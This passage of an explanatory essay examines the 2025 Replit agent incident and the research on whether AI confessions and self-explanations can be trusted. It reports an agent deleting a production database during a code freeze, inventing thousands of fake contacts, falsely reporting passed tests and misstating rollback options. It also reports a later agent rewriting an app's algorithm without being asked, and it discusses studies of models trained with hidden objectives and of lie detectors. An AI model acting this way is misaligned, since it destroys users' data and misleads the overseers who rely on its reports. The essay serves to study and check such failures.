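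The agent was just as specific about the command that emptied the database. Masad wrote that the agent had deleted data from the production database, although he didn't say which command it had used. This was the only admission about an act that someone else was in a position to check, and the main part of it was true.

The agent did not agree to everything, either. California Insider reports that Lemkin found its apology letter "full of half truths". If the agent had only been repeating his accusations back to him, he would presumably have got the confession he wanted. But letters of apology to a company's staff usually soften things, so a model imitating them would too.

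People find confessions persuasive mainly because few of us incriminate ourselves without a reason. That doesn't apply to the agent, which faced no punishment. It also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked. The model could probably still see the command it had run, since it was likely in the conversation, but it had to guess at the consequences.

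### The wording of the questions

One of the few questions Lemkin published shows how he put things to the agent. After the deletion, he asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) quotes the agent as replying that it had "deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze". The only word it added was "active". The reply was true, but it contained almost nothing that wasn't in the question. The name of the command is much better evidence because the question didn't contain it.

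No comparable question by Jason Lemkin survives from 16 July, so nobody can tell whether the agent chose the words "lazy" and "deceptive" itself or repeated his. He had been calling it a liar since at least 14 July, so the idea of deception was probably already in the conversation. He may also have taken "deceptive" from the agent, since the word appears in his post of 17 July, the day after the agent used it.

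A model will sometimes accept a baseless accusation. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger told ChatGPT that, in a conversation the previous month, it had urged a start-up to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. There had been no such conversation, but ChatGPT apologised for its advice. This is a joke and a single example, but the set-up is similar to Lemkin's because the user states the offence as a fact and asks the model to account for it. Goedecke suspects something like this happened in Lemkin's sessions, though he was also guessing from the public posts.

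### What a model knows about its own reasons

When a user asks an agent why it ran a command, the model can read in the conversation that it did, but its reasons usually aren't written down. It has to produce an explanation that fits the record. That explanation might partly reconstruct the processing that led to the command, since the same model is processing much of the same text, but it might equally be what a programmer in that position would say.

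*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that models' explanations are often plausible but sometimes systematically fail to describe what determined their decisions. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why a transcript can't settle whether an explanation reflects the real cause. If researchers change something they know affects a model's answer and the model's explanation doesn't mention it, the model may have put together its explanation without using the real cause, or it may have used the cause without naming it. Both would produce the same text, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computation.

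Lemkin couldn't see the instructions that Replit gave the agent. If one of them pushed it to deliver a working app no matter what, the agent could still have told him that it was lazy. Even a complete record of the chat wouldn't show whether the cause was laziness or the instruction.

The agent also ran on two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. If Opus invented the people on 13 July and Sonnet was running when Lemkin demanded an explanation, the confession to lying on purpose came from a model that had no part in the lie. Its first-person account would have been an interpretation of the other model's behaviour, based on the transcript. Nobody has published which model was running at either time.

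*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a model's statement about itself counts as introspection only if the model's internal state helped cause the statement. The paper classifies one of its two examples as mimicry of the way people talk about themselves. It classifies the other as introspection because the model reached its conclusion by a visible chain of reasoning about itself.

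"I panicked" doesn't come close to meeting that standard. People who have broken something in a hurry often say they panicked, so a model trained on human writing could easily produce the phrase whatever happened inside it. The rest of the sentence is more useful because a log would show whether a query really returned nothing just before the command ran. If it did, and the database still held its records, the query was faulty. But the wording is also very close to the agent's first message to Lemkin that evening, which Hackaday quotes as "now the database appears empty". The model may have reused that description of the damage as its reason for causing it. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* nevertheless repeats the explanation as the cause of the incident, with "panicked" in quotation marks.

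There is some evidence that developers can train models to explain themselves better. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to predict how they would have behaved if their input had been different. When the models' behaviour changed, their descriptions of it changed too, even though the answers they were trained on stayed the same. The models came to describe their own behaviour better than their training material did. But these models had special training, and researchers can check predictions of what a model would do by running it. It is much harder to check a model's account of why it took one particular action in the past.

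### How often models confess falsely

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute came across false confessions while testing lie detectors. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report asking three ordinary models whether they had any of four bad habits, such as fabricating academic citations or subtly promoting themselves, with 40 questions on each. Nobody had trained the models to have these habits.

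| Model | False confessions, out of 160 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 0.6% |

The older Llama model also contradicted itself, answering yes when asked if it had a hidden objective and no when asked if it had a secret one.

Cooney and colleagues put similar questions to a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to have a real hidden objective, which was to exploit the biases of the programs that score a model's answers. For this version, the true answer to eleven of the questions was yes, but it answered yes to only three. The ordinary Llama, which had no such objective, answered yes to four of the same eleven. The numbers are too small for that difference to mean anything, but an admission from the trained version clearly wasn't evidence that the admission was true. It also falsely answered that it had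 a secret objective to take over the world.

The tests didn't include Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4. Both are more capable than Llama 3.3, and the low rates for the two Qwen models suggest that newer models rarely confess when asked a plain question once.

Lemkin probably asked more than once, since he said the agent had "finally" admitted lying. If a model falsely confesses 2.5 per cent of the time and each answer is independent, the chance of at least one false confession in five attempts is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12 per cent. At Llama's rate of 19.4 per cent, it is about 66 per cent. The answers in a real conversation aren't independent. A model that has already denied something may keep denying it, or an increasingly angry user may pressure it into confessing. Either way, a confession at the fifth attempt is weaker evidence than one at the first, and we can't tell from Lemkin's posts how many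 denials came before it.

A neutral question would have made the agent's admissions slightly stronger evidence. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asks models whether they made any inaccurate statements or left out key facts in their last response, and counts a reply as a confession if the model admits to incorrect or misleading information or to an omission. The question doesn't accuse the model of anything, and it covers only the model's own response, which the model can reread.

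### What would make it a lie

Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, and note that the everyday meaning also requires an intention to deceive. They add that the model must know the statement is false in the context where it makes it, not just in some other conversation.

By this definition, some of what Lemkin called lying was not lying. Adding 4,000 fictional people to a database is part of a lie only if the agent tells the user they are real. A report that a test passed is true even if the test passed only because of a hard-coded answer. The false claim about the rollback was probably a mistake.

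The behavior Lemkin described as "lying about our unit test" may be the closest to a lie in the strict sense. If the test output showed three failures and the agent then reported that all three tests had passed, the model had the correct result in its context and wrote the opposite. That could reasonably be called lying, at least if lying doesn't require intent. If the agent never ran the tests, its report was still false, and the missing command would show that it had no basis for the claim.

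In a long project, a model that invented people on Sunday may no longer have the command that created them in its conversation by Wednesday. It would then find thousands of executives in the table and could call them SaaStr's contacts in good faith, if a model can have good faith. Lemkin suggested something similar after the deletion. In SaaStr's *Why Vibe Coding is On Fire But Also Can't Be Trusted*, he corrects his remark that Claude lies, saying that "more accurately" it "speaks truthfully about facts … it has made up". If that is right, the agent did fabricate the records, but many of its later statements about them weren't lies.

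Any reasoning the models wrote before acting would be the most direct evidence of what they believed, but nobody has published it. Matter's agents sometimes left notes acknowledging a rule before they broke it. A similar note from Lemkin's agent, saying that the contacts were fake but the user didn't need to know, would be far stronger evidence than any apology. In the experiments by Cooney and colleagues, the best lie detector for models trained to lie was another model that read their written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. This figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers had discarded any responses from these models whose reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief.

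They also tried to detect lies from the models' internal activity. For one detector, a probe, they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and measured its activity as it answered, ignoring the answer. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.81 on models that researchers had instructed to lie, but only 0.65 on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Lemkin had no access to Claude's internal activity, so he couldn't have used such a detector.

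Without the reasoning, the best substitute is behaviour that makes sense only if the model knew the truth. Cooney and colleagues used this approach to check the beliefs they had trained into their models. One model believed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about the user into French, it used feminine forms.

The equivalent in Lemkin's project would be a script with a name like `generateFakeExecutives`, followed by a message calling the results SaaStr's network. Another would be code that left the invented people out of a mailing but still counted them on the contacts page. Either would show that the agent was acting on the information that the people were fake while telling the user otherwise.

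Intent is harder to establish, but it would also leave evidence. If Lemkin objected to the fake data and the agent then renamed the script to sound like an import, that would look like concealment. If the agent kept the name and added more fake people the next time a page broke, a habit of careless repair would be the better explanation.

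## Checks that expose fabrication, and what Replit changed

Lemkin couldn't read the agent's code, but he could have caught most of the fabrication he reported without doing so. The checks below would have exposed invented records and faked test results, but preventing them was up to Replit and the model's developer.

### Checks that need no programming

A test runner is the program that runs an app's tests and prints each result, then a total such as "12 passed, 0 failed". In a project like Lemkin's, typing `npm test` in the command window usually starts it, so the user sees the actual results instead of the agent's summary. The user can check how many tests ran, whether the runner skipped any, and whether the run came after the latest code change. This exposes a false claim that tests passed when they failed or never ran. It doesn't expose code that has the expected answer typed into it,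 because the test does pass.

Running the tests in a separate session helps expose fabricated results. The user opens a new conversation, doesn't mention what the first agent claimed, and asks the new agent to run the tests and show the full output. The new agent has no earlier claims to stay consistent with. The user can also ask it to break the matching function on purpose, in a copy of the project, and run the tests again. If they still pass, they weren't testing the function. This is called mutation testing.

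A user needs inputs the agent hasn't seen to catch a hard-coded answer. Lemkin could have compared the scores for a founder and an executive he knew would suit each other with the scores for a pair who obviously wouldn't. But running tests carried some risk in July 2025, because Replit couldn't promise him that a unit test wouldn't affect the app's only database.

The simplest check for invented people is to record where each contact came from. An extra column in the contacts table holds the name of the source file and the record's line number in it, and any record with a blank there is suspect. The agent would probably fill in the column and could do so falsely, so the user has to compare the records with the original file, kept somewhere the agent can't change it. Counting the records catches additions but not overwriting, which leaves the total the same. Comparing email addresses catches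 both, and a spreadsheet can check all the records at once by listing every address that is in the app but not in the original.

### What a random sample can catch

Someone without an original list can pick records at random and try to contact the people named in them. If every record is invented, one check is enough. If 10 per cent are invented, 20 checks miss the fabrication about 12 per cent of the time, because the chance that all 20 records are real is 0.9²⁰.

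| Share of records invented | Chance that 5 checks miss it | Chance that 20 checks miss it | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 29 |
| 50% | 3% | About 1 in a million | 5 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the user recognises every invented person they check, which is optimistic. Real people ignore emails and change jobs, and a made-up name may happen to belong to somebody. If 10 per cent of the records are invented and the user spots only 70 per cent of those they check, each check has a 7 per cent chance of exposing one, and 20 checks expose none 23 per cent of the time. The user should also choose the records with a spreadsheet's random numbers, because an agent asked for a sample might pick the first 20 rows, which could all be real.

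If nobody in Lemkin's database of 4,000 existed, as he said on the podcast, looking up one person would have exposed the fabrication. If the 4,000 shared a list with the 1,206 real executives, about 77 per cent of the entries were invented, and three random checks would have turned up only real people about 1 per cent of the time. Lemkin seems to have noticed quickly, since Rebholz dates both the fake people and Lemkin's complaint to 13 July. A few leftover fakes would have been much harder to find. If 60 of the 1,206 executives he later recovered were fakes from that weekend, 20 random checks would have missed all of them 36 per cent of the time.

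### The changes Replit announced

Masad announced most of Replit's changes in his post of 20 July 2025, which NDTV quotes, including his promise to refund Lemkin "for the trouble". Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* later described the features again. They were all responses to the deletion and do much less to address fabrication.

Separate development and production databases help the most, because they keep invented people out of the live data. Replit first offered this separation as a beta for new apps, and heise online reported that all users would get it automatically within weeks. But a user who tests the app in development will still see the invented people. The separation also doesn't cover code, so a fallback that shows made-up people goes live when the user publishes the app.

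Replit released its planning-only mode as Plan Mode, which lets users discuss ideas "without initiating any changes to your codebase", according to the announcement on PulseAugur. It mainly protects against unwanted edits, but it also helps a little against fabrication, because a user can ask the agent which contacts it made up without the risk that it starts "fixing" them. The answer would still need checking. Lemkin thought the mode would have let him keep asking questions during his freeze, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

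Replit made only one change aimed at a false statement by the agent. It gave the agent access to Replit's documentation because the agent had wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. SaaStr wrote that this "directly addresses the deception issue we experienced", but it does not address the fabricated user records or test reports.

One-click restore is meant for recovering deleted data, but it can also remove invented records if the user knows when they first appeared and picks an earlier checkpoint. A user who hasn't noticed them will restore them along with everything else.

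### An agent that tests its own apps

Replit's work on fabrication came later, with an agent that tests apps in a real browser and tries to fix what it finds, according to Replit's *Agent 3 Launch* (2025), published that September. Michele Catasta, whose team builds the agent, explained the reason at a conference a couple of months later, in *The Three Pillars of Autonomy* (2025). Catasta called the problem "painted doors", such as a button that isn't connected to anything or a page showing mock data instead of data from the database. Lemkin had complained about something very similar.

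Replit's internal evaluations found that more than 30 per cent of individual features were broken when the agent first connected them, and Catasta said that almost every app had at least one broken feature or painted door. These figures are consistent, because if 30 per cent of features fail independently, an app with ten features has about a 3 per cent chance (0.7¹⁰) of having none broken. Catasta gave no sample size or method. The 30 per cent figure includes ordinary bugs that the agent may not have hidden from anyone, so it isn't a rate of fabrication.

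Catasta was blunter about the models than Replit had been in July. He said one purpose of the testing was to overcome "the laziness of frontier models" by checking that tasks they report as complete really are. Lemkin's agent had also called itself lazy, but Catasta was describing models in general and didn't mention Lemkin.

Catasta's account of Replit's users makes it harder to put much of the blame on Lemkin. The first version of the agent, in 2024, relied on users to click through their apps and report faults, but the team quickly found that they didn't want to. "I can't trust our users to make technical decisions", Catasta said, comparing the product to a driverless taxi whose passenger sits in the back without a steering wheel. Lemkin spent most of his time checking, which made him considerably more diligent than the customer Replit was designing for.

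Agent 3 hands testing to a second agent, which starts with an empty conversation and reports its final observation to the main agent. Replit did this because the main agent got confused when browser actions and code changes were mixed in one conversation, but it also means the tester doesn't read all of the main agent's earlier claims. The tester writes scripts that operate the app, and can read the database and logs. In an example from the written version of the talk, the test adds a task to a to-do list, reloads the page and checks that the task is still there.

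That kind of test would catch a contacts page whose people exist only in the page's code, because the database would have no matching rows. It would probably miss invented people whom the agent had saved to the database, because they would still appear after a reload and in searches. Nothing inside the app shows that a person with a plausible name and job title doesn't exist, so the tester would need SaaStr's original list.

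According to Replit's *App Testing*, users can also watch the browser live during a test or watch a recording afterwards, and the agent summarizes what it tested. The recording is a useful check for people who can't read code, and Lemkin didn't have it. But the agent chooses what to test, and the demonstration Codex faked for Luu is a reason not to treat a convincing video as proof.

In December 2025, Zhong, Zhao and Carelli called the same fault "Potemkin interfaces", meaning features that look functional but aren't, in *Enabling Agent 3 to Self-Test at Scale with REPL-Based Verification*. Their system combines a REPL, an interactive session that runs code a piece at a time and shows each result, with the browser, so that the agent can test an app through both code and clicks.

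### Reminders not to use mock data

In January 2026, Li, Kumar and colleagues described how Replit keeps its agent reliable over long sessions. Their Replit post, *Decision-Time Guidance*, came closest to acknowledging what Lemkin had reported. According to a detailed summary by the software company ZenML, *Decision-Time Guidance for Long-Trajectory Agentic Coding Systems* (2026), earlier models would sometimes "mock data to pass tasks" or carry out dangerous deletions without asking the user, both of which Lemkin had complained about.

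Replit found that its models often followed habits acquired in training instead of written rules, especially in long conversations. This may be why Lemkin's standing instructions and capital letters had so little effect. Replit then tried putting short reminders at the end of the conversation, just before the model's next step, where they have more influence. But the agent obeyed a reminder to avoid mock data less when Replit combined it with three or more others.

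Replit eventually settled on a small, cheap model that reads the recent conversation before each step and adds only the relevant reminders from a set of hundreds. When it detects repeated failed attempts, it prompts the agent to consult a different model, which makes a new plan without seeing the failures. Lemkin had been giving users similar advice since July 2025, when he told them to start a new agent after three requests, but Replit's version doesn't depend on the user noticing the problem.

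ZenML notes that Replit published no figures for how much the system improved reliability. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often its agent now invents data. Complaints on Replit's user forum suggest that the problem outlasted the July changes. In *How to get replit to stop faking / hallucinating when building?*, one user wrote that when the agent failed to fetch data from another service, it made up results "instead of telling me". In *Feedback on Claude's tendency to produce fallback/mock implementations*, another user reports still finding mock data despite forbidding it in every request. The second post is undated, but it mentions letting the agent build for 200 minutes, the limit that came with Agent 3, so it was probably written after September 2025.

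A few forum posts show that a user can give the right instruction and still get invented data, which counts against the idea that Lemkin's prompts were the main cause. There are too few posts to tell how common this is.

### What Lemkin did differently

Lemkin was pleased with the changes but thought they left a lot undone. As of 26 July he was still using Replit after what he called "mega improvements", according to SFist. SaaStr gave Replit "kudos (mostly)" in a post on the new release and listed what vibe coding platforms still lacked, including a full record of every AI decision and a rule that apps must pass proper tests before going live. Both would have helped with the fabrication more than anything Replit announced that month.

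Lemkin also changed how he worked. In a post from about August 2025, SaaStr described three new apps, including a calculator that estimates what a start-up is worth. For the calculator, Lemkin worked out the statistics in Claude first, checked them against real deals, and gave Replit only finished tables to display, so the agent had fewer chances to invent numbers. He also advised against believing agents that report having tested something ("No they didn't").

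The agent's calculator code still contained an error, which skewed valuations for deals under $5 million by 37 per cent. The code passed his basic tests, and he took three weeks to find the error because it appeared only with unusual deals. The table above also shows that a handful of checks will usually miss rare faults.

In its later guide to vibe coding, SaaStr put testing at 60 per cent of the work and told users to verify every claim independently. A post from late 2025 suggested a written checklist for each feature, a page for browsing the database directly, a log of actions and an automatic health check, which SaaStr ran every six hours. A database page would have shown the invented people at once. The advice to have the agent explain its logic and build the health check is weaker, because it relies on the agent to check its own work.

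Lemkin's warnings about invented data stayed general, and the specific cases he described later involve false explanations and unreported changes. In April 2026, SaaStr reported that an agent it had built to rank conference sessions stopped after reading 50, so a popular session dropped out of the top ten. When asked why, the agent blamed the company that supplied the data, then a supposed earlier instruction. When the team pushed back, it admitted it had no record of the cause and had been "constructing a theory". This is a better-documented example of what Lemkin faced in July 2025, because the team already knew that both explanations were false.

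That summer, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a document of Lemkin's loose ideas in his online files and rewrote the scoring algorithm of an app on Replit that matches chief executives with sales leaders. SaaStr's *The Agents, Episode 12, with Jason Lemkin and Amelia Lerutte* reports that he learned of this only because an on-screen message mentioned the document. He disconnected Claude from both his online files and Replit. He wrote that agents used to fail obviously, but now "they hand you something that looks finished". By his own account at the time, his agent was already doing this in July 2025.

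### His ties to Replit

Lemkin became one of Replit's best-known customers. In late 2025 he gave a presentation at the company about more than ten apps he had built with its agent, and SaaStr (2025) called the agent "part of my team". By then he explained the July failure by saying that he had chosen too complex an app and that the agent had been "too immature", without mentioning the invented people.

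Masad and Lemkin shared a session at Lemkin's conference in May 2026, according to SaaStr (2026). The conference also offered SaaStr's *Live Vibe Coding Class* (2026), in which attendees would build a first version of an app with Replit in 30 minutes. Lemkin had earlier dismissed as "complete nonsense" the claim that people could build a rival to major business software in 20 minutes. Replit's president and sales chief also attended, and the company's team interviewed Lemkin on stage. SaaStr's *A Deep Dive with the Replit Team on Our Agents* (2026) explains that the agent running his marketing is built on Replit. The article doesn't mention any payment.

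In a similar incident in that article, Lemkin asked the marketing agent about low registration among investors, and it told him that attendance was great. When he told it to try harder, it agreed that the numbers were down. He might have called this lying in July 2025, but here it opens a story about an excellent marketing email.

Lemkin's business now depends on Replit, which gives him reasons to describe its agent as a flawed colleague that improved. This dependence doesn't explain why he stopped saying that the agent had lied on purpose, since he had already shifted the blame towards the Claude models within about a week of the deletion. Masad had offered the refund by then, but the stage appearances came later. Lemkin also kept publishing unflattering stories about agents, including ones on Replit.

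The later accounts are also less exact. SaaStr's post from about August 2025 says the agent deleted the database and fabricated "replacement data to cover up bugs", which merges the two episodes much as the news retellings did. The later guide says Lemkin worked on the project for a month, although the deletion came on the eighth or ninth day. SaaStr's post on the new release switches between "our" database and "his", as if more than one writer had worked on it. In April 2026 Lemkin wrote that he co-writes his posts with Claude, so some of the wording in his recent accounts of dishonest agents may come from a model.
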